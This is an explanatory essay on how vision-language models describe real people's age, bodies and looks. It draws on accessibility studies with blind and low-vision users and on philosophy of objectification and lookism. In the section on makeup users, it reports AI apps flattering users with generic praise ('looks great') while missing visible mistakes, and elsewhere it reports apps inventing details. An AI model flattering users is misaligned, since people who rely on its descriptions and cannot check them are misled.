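# How vision-language models should describe the age, body and attractiveness of real people

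## What kinds of statement does a model make when it describes a person?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Chatbots that accept photographs use these models, and so do apps that describe pictures to blind people. Many of the photographs show real people who never agreed to be described. Besides clothes and posture, a description can cover a person's age, body and looks. On these subjects, the person asking and the person pictured may want different things.

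### How a photograph becomes text

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, Vo (2026) divides the work of almost every vision-language model into three steps: encoding, reasoning and decoding. To encode a photograph, the model first treats it as a grid of small squares called patches. The Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, so a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 rows of 36 patches, or 1,296 in all. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what the picture shows, and a projector converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. Most current large vision-language models combine an encoder, a projector and a language model in this way, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running them more efficiently. *A failure of Imagination* (2026)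 reports that in Qwen 2.5 VL, a widely used open model, the patch vectors go into the language model's input alongside the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words).

The language model then writes its description one token at a time. Each new token depends on the photograph, the prompt and everything written so far:

p(description | photo, prompt) = p(token 1 | photo, prompt) × p(token 2 | photo, prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | photo, prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

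Suppose the text so far is "A woman with short". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The image patches around the head may make "grey" likely and "red" unlikely. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation also depends on the prompt, so "Describe this image" and "How old is she?" produce different text from the same patches. The same procedure produces "grey", "60" and "beautiful", without marking which is a report of something visible, which is a guess and which is a matter of taste.

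A caption also leaves out most of what an image shows. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen photograph whose caption mentions only wooden cabinets and black appliances. The paper calls the choice of what is salient "inherently subjective". Models learn what to mention from the captions in their training data. For COCO, a popular collection of about 123,000 images, paid workers wrote captions following instructions such as "describe all the important parts of the scene". Another collection, Conceptual Captions, uses the alt text that came with its 3.3 million web images.

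Alt text is a written description attached to an online image in the web page's code, where most sighted visitors never see it. Blind and low-vision (BLV) users, who rely wholly or partly on descriptions to learn what an image shows, reach it through a screen reader, a program that turns the contents of a screen into speech or Braille. A screen reader typically announces "image" and then reads the alt text aloud, according to the University of Washington's *Why Alt Text Matters for Web Accessibility* (2025). The right text depends on the page as well as the picture. The web standards body W3C gives the example of a bird in its *Images Tutorial*: the exact type may matter little on a website about parks but a good deal on one about birds. Traditionally, the person who uploaded an image wrote the alt text, if anyone did. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues,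 2021) describes how platforms turned to automatic descriptions because so many images had no alt text.

### Four statements about one photograph

Human describers have no settled way of talking about people in pictures. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Talking about other people*, examined the descriptions that crowd-workers wrote for two large image collections and found so much variety that they drew up a taxonomy of it. For age, body and looks, a coarser division will do. Imagine a holiday snapshot of a woman of about 60, in a swimsuit, on a beach. A model might write any of these sentences about her:

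- Feature statement: "A woman with short grey hair stands in shallow water in a navy one-piece swimsuit."
- Estimate: "She is about 60."
- Appraisal: "She is beautiful, and the swimsuit flatters her."
- Sexualised description: "Her wet swimsuit clings to her curves and shows off her cleavage."

The feature statement describes what is visible, so anyone with a clear view of the photograph can check it. If it mentions water and the picture shows none, it is wrong, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate or make mistakes with low-quality, rotated or very small images. The statement can also be more exact than the picture allows. Wang and colleagues count it as an error when a caption uses "apple" but the picture supports only "fruit". Calling a swimsuit "navy" when the picture shows only that it is dark would be the same kind of mistake. The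 word "woman" can refer to how a person appears or how they identify. For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators recorded a "perceived gender presentation" from visual cues, while the paper reserves gender identity for cases where people can report their own.

A feature statement can be accurate and still be out of place. Hanley and colleagues use the example of a wheelchair. Software can probably detect one with high confidence, and people broadly agree on what counts as one, but whether to mention it depends on what the picture is about and who is listening.

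The estimate is about a fact outside the picture. Skin and hair are evidence of age, but checking the estimate requires the woman's date of birth and the date of the photograph. She may be 48 and look older, or she may have been 60 when someone took the picture twenty years ago. Claude could not use the date stored in the image file to correct the second error, because it does not receive that metadata. Changing the wording to "She looks about 60" makes the estimate a claim about how old she appears to viewers, which can be true even if she is 48. The annotators in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* made this kind of claim when they sorted people into young, middle, older or unknown, because they recorded a perceived age range and had no birth dates.

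To call the woman "beautiful" is to judge her looks against a standard. Two people who agree about every visible detail of the photograph can disagree about the word, and no document could settle the question as a birth certificate could settle her age. Wang and colleagues class attractiveness, along with mood, ethnicity and occupation, as "non-imageable", meaning that a captioner needs something beyond the image to infer it. An appraisal can still go wrong in checkable ways. It may rest on a mistaken feature, such as a cut that the swimsuit does not have, or it may be praise that the model would have produced for any photograph given the same prompt. A score such as "7 out of 10" looks like a measurement but has no agreed unit.

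The sexualised description may contain nothing false, since the swimsuit may well be wet and close-fitting. But it focuses on the woman's breasts and curves over everything else in view, and its verbs present her as being on display. "Shows off" even suggests that she intends this, though a snapshot of someone standing in the sea is no evidence of intention. "A close-fitting navy swimsuit" describes the same garment without sexualising her. The two versions differ mostly in tone and in which details they include, so checking each word against the photograph would miss most of the difference.

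Real captions mix these kinds of statement freely. "She looks great for her age" is an appraisal that also contains an estimate of her age. "A grandmother enjoys her holiday" goes further, because the photograph doesn't show that she has grandchildren or is on holiday. People make such inferences too. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch, German and English-speaking crowd-workers all suggested that the woman in one photograph was the grandmother. An ungrounded inference is a claim about a person that neither the image nor the accompanying text supports. The term also appears in AI companies' rules.

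The kind of statement a model makes depends on the request as well as the words. An unrequested mention is a remark on age, body or looks that the request did not call for. "About 60" is an answer if someone asks how old the woman looks, but an unrequested mention if they ask what the sign behind her says.

### Describing a person and identifying one

Identifying a person means saying who they are, while describing them means saying how they look. "That is my aunt" identifies the woman on the beach but does not describe her hair or swimsuit. Some companies block identification. Anthropic, for example, states that Claude refuses to name people in images. A rule against naming people would not block any of the four sentences about the woman, because none of them contains a name.

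She may still be identifiable under the wider test used by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which treats a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish that person from other people. The ICO's *What are identifiers and related factors?* gives the example of a post office with more than one employee called John Smith, where the name alone is not enough but blonde hair, green eyes and a tattoo on the right arm single out the right man. According to the ICO's *Can we identify an individual indirectly from the information we have*, operators of a shopping centre's cameras who pick out a stranger by physical characteristics have identified that stranger, even without a name.

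What a description reveals about a person depends largely on what the listener already knows. The ICO gives an example in *What happens when different organisations process the same data for different purposes?* A journalist photographs a crowded beach for a newspaper story about record temperatures and has no interest in who the bathers are. One bather has told their employer they need to attend a funeral. A colleague sees the newspaper, recognises the bather and emails a scan to the manager, who starts disciplinary proceedings.

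Words can lead to recognition in the same way. Suppose a blind man finds the photograph of the woman in the navy swimsuit in the holiday album of a colleague who travelled alone, and asks a model about it. The model describes a woman of about 60 with grey hair, wearing a swimsuit, and he knows who she is. Every other statement in the description, including any appraisal of her body, is then about someone he works with.

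### Who is involved, and in what setting

Four parties have a stake in a description: the photographed person, the uploader who puts the image online or gives it to the model, the requester who asks for the description, and the wider audience, which is everyone else the description reaches. In the beach example, the woman's niece might post the snapshot, a blind friend might ask about it, and the niece's other followers or the woman herself might come across the description later. Hanley and colleagues point out that the person in a photograph may see a label that a platform attaches to it, whereas a conclusion that a blind user draws from visual details remains private.

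One person can fill several of these roles, and who fills which depends largely on the setting. In automatic alt text, the platform has every image described in advance, and any screen reader user who comes to the post may hear the description. Facebook introduced such a feature in 2016, and Hanley and colleagues put the number of images uploaded there at 350 million a day. Nobody has asked about the woman on the beach in particular, so the system can't infer from a question which details matter.

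When a blind or low-vision user asks an assistive app about an image, they usually hear the answer in private. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) mentions one such app, Be My AI, and a plug-in that adds image descriptions to the screen reader NVDA. The user often cannot check the description against the picture, and the person in the picture will seldom learn that anyone asked about it.

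When someone asks a model about a photograph of another person, the requester chooses the question and may be able to see the picture themselves. The reply goes only to the requester at first, but they can share it. When someone asks about a photograph of themselves, the person described has requested the description and is the first to read it. Other people in the background, such as fellow bathers in a beach photograph, have not asked to be described.

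Where an image appears can change how it should be described within any of these settings. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel give the example of a photograph of a woman crossing a street. On her own social media page, a suitable description might be "Mari smiles while crossing a crosswalk in New York", while on a dress shop's site it would cover the fabric, length and pattern of her sundress and not mention Mari. Many tools send the model only the image. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel built a browser extension that also sends text from the surrounding page, which gives the model some indication of why the picture is there. For the beach photograph, the model could use that text to distinguish a swimwear catalogue from a family album.

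In bulk captioning, a developer runs a model over a large collection of images to produce training data for other models. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, one Qwen model wrote new captions for a collection of web images, and the researchers used the same captions in all their multimodal training runs. The developer requests all the captions at once, and no person may ever read the one about the woman on the beach. The next model learns from such captions what to mention when it describes a person.

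## What do blind and low-vision people want to know about how people look?

The details blind and low-vision people want about a person's looks depend mostly on why they are interested in the picture. Someone buying a shirt may need to know how big the person wearing it is, while someone reading a company's recruitment page may care more about whether the staff look unhappy. Blind and low-vision people also disagree, particularly about whether software should describe people's appearance at all.

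### How wants change with the website

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision adults in the United States. The title comes from a participant's complaint that Facebook sometimes described an image only as "person, shoes, and trees". She wondered whether the person was wearing only shoes and standing on top of a tree.

In interviews of up to two hours, participants opened websites and apps where they would expect to find pictures and talked about what a good description would include. The interviews covered seven kinds of source. For productivity software such as Word and electronic publications such as textbooks, participants mostly said it depended on what the image was for. For the other five, they had definite preferences about what descriptions should say about people.

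| Source | What participants wanted to hear about people | Why |
|---|---|---|
| News | Who they are, what they are doing, their expressions, sometimes their race | To understand why the editors chose the picture |
| Social networks | Who is there, facial expressions, body language, any remarkable clothes | To decide how to respond to the post |
| Shopping | The model's body shape and how the garment fits it | To judge how it would fit them |
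| Employment | Expressions, clothes, racial diversity | To judge what working there would be like |
| Dating | Hair colour and style, body type or weight; for some, eye colour, skin tone or tattoos | To learn what a sighted visitor would see |

Body shape came up for only two sources, shopping and dating. When shopping, one woman wanted to know whether the model was "really skinny" or plus-size, because that helped her picture how a shirt would fit. A describer who left out the model's build to be polite would omit the detail she needed. For dating sites, participants were curious about body type and weight for their own sake, and some wanted to hear about any defining physical feature a sighted person would notice at once. None of the 28 participants had ever visited a dating site, so their answers about dating are guesses about what they would want.

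The researchers also made a table of everything that at least one participant wanted, with rows for hair colour, eye colour and tattoos but none for age. Blind people may still care how old someone is, since earlier research that Stangl and colleagues review recommends giving age in captions for social media.

Some participants objected to judgments of beauty. One man did not want "a third party telling me they think someone is handsome or beautiful". A woman asked whether describing a person isn't always a judgment call, and worried that differences in taste would be lost to a single norm. Participants were more willing to ask for an opinion on someone's looks if they knew the person giving it. That makes sense, because a listener can learn what a sighted friend means by "handsome" and allow for it, but has no such history with a model.

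Participants also differed on how much detail to include. One woman wanted as much as possible and said, "I'd rather be on sensory overload", while a younger one no longer had time for details like a bird flying overhead. Some wanted race mentioned when the story concerned social justice or culture, and others wanted it mentioned every time because sighted people can see it. Still others doubted that anyone could determine race from a picture.

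Stangl and colleagues set out to record the range of views and did not report how many people held each, so their interviews can show that some blind and low-vision people want to know a model's build, but not that most do.

### When appearance matters, and in what words

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) extended the debate about race to gender and disability. They interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants rely on descriptions and are also often misdescribed by other people. Nineteen knew of times when someone had got their identity wrong, and 13 of those 19 people said it had significantly harmed them.

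Eleven participants often wondered what other people looked like and thought that anyone who wanted this information should have it, though nearly all of them felt embarrassed to ask. Nineteen considered it particularly important when identity was the subject of a conversation. Between 10 and 13 participants named each of three other situations:

- learning who appears in the media, including whether the model for a hair product has hair like theirs
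- "reading a room" before deciding how openly to speak, and finding people like themselves
- looking for a particular perspective, such as a book by an author from a certain background

One participant, who is Indian, learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague complained that she, a Black woman, earned much less than a man at work. The participant thought the two of them might have had such conversations earlier if she had known her colleague was Black.

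But the same participant also worried that a describer who always mentions skin colour might draw a listener's attention to it more often than a sighted viewer would notice it. A sighted person looking at a birthday photograph can take in a guest's skin tone while thinking about the cake, but a listener hears one detail at a time, in an order the describer has chosen. Others feared that routine description would pressure minorities to disclose more about themselves than they wished.

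Participants wanted to hear about other people's appearance much more often than they described their own. Of the 21 who wrote descriptions for the photographs they posted, 20 regularly described actions and clothing, but only three regularly mentioned their race, gender or disabilities. Much of this difference arose because they were posting to friends, who mostly knew what they looked like. Many said they would consider describing their appearance in a public post or when speaking about identity.

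The participants largely agreed on wording. They thought a describer who can ask the person in the photograph should use that person's own terms. When the describer cannot confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details to labels, such as skin tone instead of race, hair and clothes instead of gender, and a white cane instead of a disability.

Two participants disagreed, arguing that a sighted describer who has already assumed someone's identity withholds information by leaving the assumption out. Another participant pointed out that "medium skin tone" may mean little to someone who has never perceived colour. Bennett and colleagues did not ask how participants wanted age or beauty described, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that the same people would prefer "grey hair" to "elderly".

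They were much more divided about AI. Several had tried Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that sometimes estimated the age and gender of people in a photograph. One woman let her daughter's friends play with it, and they were delighted when it guessed 16. The app sometimes described a participant who is neither a man nor a woman as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man, which the participant found both funny and frustrating.

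Interviewers asked 25 participants to weigh better access against the risk of misdescription. Six still wanted companies to release AI descriptions of race, gender and disability. "I favor something rather than nothing", one participant said. Nine wanted companies to hold back for now but hoped for a later release. One of them expected that AI misgendering her photographs would be "one more microaggression" from technology that was supposed to help. The remaining ten doubted that AI should do this at all. Twenty-four of the 25 thought people should be able to control how AI describes them and to opt out of the analysis.

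The split shows the arguments on each side, but not how common each view is among blind people. Bennett recruited through her own contacts, especially leaders of activist groups, and the paper acknowledges that participants may have known more than most about AI bias. The interviewers also raised the subject with anyone who had not mentioned it. In 2021, participants were mostly judging a product that did not yet exist.

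### Asking a model about other people

In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who used Be My AI every week, ten of them blind and four with low vision. The app, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, describes a photograph and then answers questions about it. The researchers also examined 50 of its descriptions, 22 from participants and 28 from social media and blogs.

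Nine participants talked about how Be My AI described people in pictures of family, friends and strangers online. One was pleased to hear that a friend was East Asian, which a blind person does not always know. But eight had had problems with accuracy or tact, including wrong genders and ages.

Be My AI also tended to end its descriptions with an interpretation, such as saying that someone looked "friendly and approachable". Some participants found these remarks useful in social situations, and others found them excessive. The clearest objections were about animals. One woman, told that her cat looked peaceful and happy, said, "maybe I just literally only want the facts of it". Another liked having the interpretation as long as she could change it.

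The biggest change since the earlier studies is that users can ask follow-up questions. In 2020, participants told Stangl and colleagues that they wanted descriptions on demand. Eleven of Xie's 14 participants used the app's "ask more" function, seven of them to learn more about people's expressions, clothes or actions. This weakens the case for putting every detail of a person's looks into the first answer, because a user who wants to know about someone's build can ask.

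Letting users ask questions doesn't entirely remove the case for volunteering details. A listener won't think to ask about a tattoo unless they suspect there is one, whereas a sighted person notices it without trying. Asking also takes effort. One participant complained that Be My AI "doesn't know what to focus on", so users had to steer it towards what they wanted.

Reports from 2026 repeat that complaint. In October, Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026) covered a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific detail they need. *Say It My Way* (2026) examines how users try to control the answers. Eleven blind people tried Be My AI in five prepared scenarios in a laboratory, then used it in daily life and each recorded at least 25 interactions, with their goals and reflections. This kind of diary suits the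 question of what people want to know because participants write down a request close to the time they make it, instead of recalling it months later in an interview.

A description can also be too guarded. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 BLV people, one of whom had received descriptions that mentioned only "two people", without skin tone or gender. She understood the privacy concerns but found the descriptions less helpful. Be My AI also blurred faces for a period in 2023.

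### Asking about one's own appearance

Requests change again when the user is the person in the photograph. Sharma and colleagues studied how blind and low-vision people in the United States manage visual privacy with generative AI, and one of their six scenarios was checking one's own appearance. Most participants did not use AI for this and instead relied on touch or asked friends and family. Some checked for stains with Be My AI or with Aira, a service that connects blind people to trained human assistants.

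Participants mostly wanted to catch embarrassing problems that were easy to fix. One woman remembered that Aira had once helped her when her bra was showing. She would consider AI for such checks if it guaranteed complete privacy and processed her face on the device. Another participant wanted to know whether an app would just report a spot on her dress or tell her exactly where it was, and how certain the app would be. Mentioning visible underwear would be intrusive in a description of a stranger, but these users are asking to be told about such problems with their own clothes.

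Makeup users want more than a check for mishaps. Li, Oharazawa and colleagues (2025), in *More than One Step at a Time*, watched over video calls as 15 blind and low-vision women put on makeup and described what they were doing. All 15 asked other people for feedback, 11 relied on touch or memory, and eight used AI apps.

The researchers then sorted the questions that came up. Ten participants asked whether they had completed a step properly, and seven asked about colour. Six asked about placement, six about symmetry and six about the amount of product. Some of these questions have plain answers, like whether there is lipstick on someone's teeth, while others call for a judgement, like whether the contour looks muddy or a colour suits the wearer's skin.

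These women wanted their own makeup judged by standards they set themselves, which is different from the third party's opinion of who was handsome that the man did not want. Several wore light, quick makeup for everyday life and bolder colours for a party. One wanted to look her age at work, "not younger or older". An appraisal that ignores the woman's aim is of little use to her, even when it is favourable. For example, an app called one participant's eyeshadow normal, but she suspected that she had put on too little.

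Some participants also complained that apps flattered them. One woman submitted a photograph to a makeup app from the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, which returned "looks great". Be My AI then found a spot on her forehead, and neither app caught a mistake in her eye makeup. Two others said that apps gave generic compliments when they wanted criticism. Participants asked for feedback that was respectful but still honest. One said "I'm not gonna dissolve" and explained that she needed someone to tell her when she was doing it wrong.

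Li and colleagues recruited only people who already had experience with makeup, and everyone who responded was a woman. The study describes in detail what such users ask, but it cannot show how many BLV people would want a model's opinion of their looks. Some would not, such as one of Xie's participants, who said she would never use AI for anything that required human subjectivity, including fashion.

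### Do listeners trust descriptions too much?

Because blind users often cannot check an answer against the picture, researchers have worried for years that they believe captions they should doubt.

The older evidence comes from a 2017 study by MacLeod, Bennett, Morris and Cutrell of how blind people experienced computer-generated captions of social media images. Later papers cite work from this period for two claims that sound contradictory. Stangl and colleagues cite the 2017 study to support the claim that many blind and low-vision people do not trust AI descriptions. Bennett and colleagues write that several of their participants said they distrusted AI descriptions, but that earlier research had found that in practice screen reader users "trusted them more than they should".

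Both claims can be true, because one is about what people say about captions in general and the other is about how they treat a particular caption. If an automatic caption reads "a man in a suit" on a post about a day at the beach, a listener may decide that the caption is wrong, or may explain the mismatch by imagining that the man came straight from the office. Someone who would tell an interviewer that AI makes mistakes can still respond in the second way.

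In newer interviews, participants often say they are cautious about trusting AI. Four of Xie's participants had caught Be My AI inventing details of their surroundings, and participants checked doubtful descriptions against their own knowledge of a place or with a sighted person. One of the makeup users said of AI feedback, "I can rely on it, but I cannot rely on it completely". Another stopped using an app as soon as she found it was giving her wrong answers.

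However, one participant in Sharma and colleagues' study used AI to read a pregnancy test, got a positive result several times, kept taking pictures until the result was negative, and then felt relieved. The account does not mention any other check. This is a single case and involves a test strip, not a person, but it suggests that someone who has just seen a model give conflicting answers may still accept the one they hoped for. A user who gets several different descriptions of their own looks could do the same.

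Other recent sources explain why over-trust might continue but do not measure it. Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026) reports research showing that models often answer without signalling uncertainty, even when they are guessing. *The AI Quagmire* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind's report on a national survey of AI users, lists overreliance on systems that may not yet be accurate among the risks for people with disabilities.

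The newer work makes over-trust plausible but does not establish how common it is. Interviews are a poor way to find out, however many people take part, because participants can only report the errors they noticed. Errors about appearance are harder to notice. One of Xie's participants heard that there was an object behind her, looked for it and found nothing. A user who hears that a stranger in a photograph is slim and about 40 can't check by touch, and may never learn that the description was wrong.

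## What can the person in the photo object to?

The woman on the beach may care how a model describes her. But she can't simply demand that it not describe her, because blind and low-vision people have a serious claim to learn what sighted people can see.

### The equal-access argument

The claim rests on an argument that looks simple when set out in steps:

1. Sighted people who look at a photograph can see how the people in it look.
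2. Blind people have a right to access comparable to that of sighted people.
3. A blind person who uses a model gets this access through the model's description.
4. Therefore the model should say how the people in the photograph look.

One screen reader user whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed argued that when a sighted person gets clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information". According to Hanley and colleagues, the Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, similarly tells its describers to share whatever they can see, as a general rule.

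Sighted people can see grey hair and a navy swimsuit, but it is less clear whether they see beauty in the same sense. A sighted person who looks at the woman forms an opinion of her looks, while a blind person who hears "she is beautiful" receives someone else's opinion. Comparable access seems to mean having enough detail to form one's own. Hanley and colleagues give this as a reason for describing visible features, which lets blind users draw their own conclusions or none.

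A list of features rarely conveys how a whole face looks. "Brown eyes, a straight nose and a wide mouth" fits many people whom most viewers would call beautiful and many whom they wouldn't. Sighted people also notice how others are likely to respond to a face, and those responses have practical consequences. Widdows (2026), in *Lookism*, cites findings that good-looking people earn more than bad-looking people, with a difference of 17 percent among men and 12 percent among women.

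Widdows also argues that tastes vary less than people like to think, because cultures around the world increasingly prize the same four features (thinness, firmness, smoothness and youth), though in different combinations. If so, "most people would probably call her good-looking" states a social fact that sighted people tend to know and blind people may not. Equal access could require at most this kind of estimate of how viewers would react. "She is beautiful" goes further, because it presents one judgment as if it were part of the picture.

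The right to comparable access also has limits. In Bennett and colleagues' study, participants who said blind people should have whatever is available to sighted people accepted that this did not justify hurtful descriptions. Sighted people may notice far more than they can politely mention. A train passenger can see that the man opposite has a large birthmark, but would not announce it to the carriage. A blind passenger learns about the birthmark only if someone mentions it. Giving blind people the same information therefore means putting it into words, and the person described can object to words in ways that they can't object to a glance.

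"The model should say it" could mean that the model should volunteer a detail or that it should give the detail when asked. Answering is often enough, because users can now ask follow-up questions. The argument therefore strongly supports describing a person's features when a user asks about them, but it offers little support for unrequested appraisals.

### Consent, labels and records

Lack of consent doesn't by itself rule out a description like "short grey hair". A woman whose niece posts a beach photo of her without asking hasn't agreed to let a model describe her. She hasn't agreed to let the niece's followers look at her hair either, but few people think they need her permission. If every description required consent, only blind people would have to ask before finding out what is in a picture.

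Consent matters more when a description goes beyond what viewers ordinarily notice. People who post photographs of themselves accept that their audience will see them, and presumably that blind members of the audience will hear what they look like, but this doesn't mean they agree to be scored out of ten. In this case, the niece posted the photograph, not the person being described.

In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers a woman who uses her lover's stomach as a pillow. Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with this if he consents or, when he is asleep, if the woman reasonably believes he wouldn't mind, provided that it causes him no pain and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. This standard is useful for describing photos because the person photographed, like the sleeper, usually can't be asked. A describer can reasonably believe that a woman in a photo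 wouldn't mind the phrase "in a navy swimsuit", but not that she wouldn't mind "shows off her cleavage".

A complaint about a false label needs less philosophical justification because the error also misleads the listener. Hanley and colleagues report that Facebook's researchers worried a wrong tag could lead a blind user to comment inappropriately on someone's photo. In Bennett's study, nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender people said that misrepresentation had hurt them significantly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. One participant had put a lot of effort into teaching others to write image descriptions, and people then used those descriptions to misgender the participant.

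An accurate label can still demean someone. Mason (2025), in *Bodily Appearance, Respect for Persons, and Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that where looks strongly affect social status, treating someone's appearance as unacceptable usually conveys that they matter less. Mason doesn't think comparing people's looks is always wrong, and likens it to ranking people's skills, which doesn't normally imply that the less skilled matter less.

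Mason allows some remarks that are negative but don't imply that a body needs changing, such as "you've got stretch marks, but so what!" By this standard, "unsightly stretch marks" is demeaning, while "stretch marks on her thighs" is not demeaning in itself, though it may be out of place in a caption. Mason also makes an exception for a friend who recommends cosmetic surgery to someone with a facial disfigurement because strangers' stares will damage her mental health. One photograph of a stranger contains too little information about her life for a model to rely on that exception.

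The woman might also object that a description makes a written record of what someone might otherwise have only glimpsed. People can copy, forward and search text. An employer with captions for a folder of applicants' photographs could search for "overweight" without opening the pictures. Text written for blind users can also reach other people unexpectedly. During an outage in July 2019, sighted Facebook users saw automatic alt text where the pictures should have been, and complained that the descriptions were vague. If the descriptions had included remarks about weight, users' friends could have read those remarks.

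One reply is that the photograph is already a record, and anyone with a copy can ask a model to describe it, so stored text adds less exposure than it used to. Still, someone has to decide to ask, whereas a platform's caption reaches people who weren't looking for the information. A private answer to one user is much more like a glance at the photo, provided the app does not keep it. The complaint is therefore strongest against public captions and stored answers.

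### Reduction to a body

Nussbaum distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing. Some of them fit descriptions of photographs much better than others.

| Form of objectification | Treating someone as | A description that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool for one's own purposes | "Eye candy for a day at the beach" |
| Denial of autonomy | Lacking self-determination | Presenting a swimmer as if she were there for viewers |
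| Inertness | Lacking agency or activity | Listing a tennis player's legs and hair but not her serve |
| Fungibility | Interchangeable with others | "Just another beach babe" |
| Violability | Something one may break or break into | Hardly applies, though guessing what is under her clothes comes close |
| Ownership | Something one can own, buy or sell | Rarely applies, except in phrases like "his trophy wife" |
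| Denial of subjectivity | Someone whose feelings don't count | Describing a crying woman's figure and not her tears |

Nussbaum treats objectification as a loose term. People sometimes use it when only one of these features is present, but more often several are.

The list is about how one person treats another, but Nussbaum also judges texts by the desires and projects that a text as a whole awakens in its readers. We can therefore ask whether a caption objectifies someone without attributing any attitude to the model that produced it.

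One of Nussbaum's examples is a caption. In April 1995, *Playboy* printed three pictures of the actress Nicollette Sheridan playing in a celebrity tennis event, with her skirt hiked up and her underpants visible, above the words "Why We Love Tennis". For Nussbaum, the caption turns a skilled player into a body for men's use. Yet it doesn't mention her body, so a filter for sexual words would let it through. A model describing the page to a blind reader might have to mention the underpants, because the caption makes little sense without them. Nussbaum separates the morality of representing something from the morality of what is represented, so an accurate description of a sexist page need not be sexist.

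Nussbaum writes that "context is everything" and gives the example of a woman about to travel to an important interview. An acquaintance tells her she could just send some pictures instead of going. The remark is almost certainly offensive, since it suggests that her accomplishments don't count. The same words from a close friend who clearly respects her work might be a welcome compliment that doesn't diminish those accomplishments.

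A model is not a friend of the person in a photograph, so its compliments resemble those of an acquaintance. But a description can mention someone's looks without leaving out the rest of the person. "A grey-haired surgeon explains a scan to a colleague" includes both her hair and what she is doing. "An attractive older woman in scrubs" omits what she is doing, and the listener learns mainly how her looks were judged.

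### One standard of beauty for everyone

Widdows argues that beauty has become an ethical ideal, meaning that people judge themselves good or bad by how well they meet it. The University of Birmingham's *Everyday Lookism and the Demands of Beauty* (2019), a briefing on this work, points to everyday phrases such as "let yourself go" and to the shame people feel about supposedly abnormal body parts. If this is right, "she has kept her figure" is a mild moral judgment as well as an aesthetic one.

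The reviewer of Widdows's *Perfect Me* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the argument that beauty is an ethical ideal was the strongest part of the book, but could not tell whether the ideal requires people to be as beautiful as possible or just to meet a minimum. The reviewer also wanted more about power, since men and women do not experience these demands equally. Neither gap much weakens the complaint about captions, which depends only on the narrower claim that people feel ashamed when they fall short. One person who sent a story to Widdows's campaign against lookism, or discrimination based on looks, had not worn open shoes in the 15 years since being teased by friends about their toes. People chose to send in these stories, so the stories can't show how common such effects are, but they do show that a casual remark can affect someone for years.

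*What's wrong with everyday lookism?* (Mason, 2021) argues that commenting on other people's looks is wrong when it is demeaning or has unjust consequences, and that the consequences may be cumulative. This is particularly relevant to models, because a man who admires only slim, young women imposes his taste on the people around him, while a company whose model favors the same looks can apply that preference to millions of strangers. Those strangers didn't choose the model and may not know that it has described them.

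The person in the photo can also object to praise, because it can imply criticism. Mason notes that someone told that their new hairstyle looks great may wonder what was wrong with the old one. If a model calls one sister in a photo beautiful and describes only the other's cardigan, it has in effect judged both sisters' looks.

Widdows and Mason would disagree about some private answers. Suppose a man asks a model whether a stranger is pretty and gets the answer no. The woman never finds out, and he treats her no differently. Widdows reserves the word "lookism" for unjust treatment that causes harm, so this would not count as lookism. Mason thinks discrimination can also be wrong because it is disrespectful, so the woman might still have a complaint. In practice, it would be hard to know that the answer hadn't affected how he treated her.

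A describer can pay attention to looks without ranking them. The philosopher Sherri Irvin recommends "aesthetic exploration", which is taking an interest in the unusual or surprising features of a body instead of deciding whether it is beautiful. "Freckles across her nose and a gap between her front teeth" is a description of this kind. Mason doubts that adults have a duty to limit themselves to such exploration, because they would have to give up the ordinary appreciation of beauty. But he supports a similar rule for children, who are more vulnerable to remarks that they take as criticism. A model describing a school photograph would therefore have especially good reason not to judge the pupils' looks.

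### When leaving something out is the problem

Leaving details out of a description can also wrong people. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a company might be paternalistic if it removed every visual clue to someone's gender, because it would be deciding which inferences blind people may draw. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised the Cooper Hewitt, says that avoiding mention of a wheelchair because the subject is difficult is "implicit censorship."

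The person in the photo may also want such details included. Some of Bennett's participants believed that people assume others are white, cisgender and nondisabled unless told otherwise, and described themselves partly to counter this. One wanted the organisers of public events to mention her cane, skin colour and hair type. Another enjoyed learning from descriptions that disabled people were doing all sorts of things. If a model leaves out the wheelchair in a picture of a mountaineering club, its user will probably imagine a club without wheelchair users.

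These reasons for mentioning features don't carry over easily to appraisals. Leaving the mountaineer's wheelchair out of a description hides the fact that she is a wheelchair user, but no comparable fact is lost if the description doesn't call her pretty.

### A stranger's photo in a dating app

Suppose a blind man comes across a woman's profile on a dating app and asks a model what she looks like. She chose the photo and posted it so that possible partners could consider her looks, which is about as close as a stranger in a photo comes to consenting to be described. She can hardly object if the model tells him her build and hair colour, which sighted users can see for themselves.

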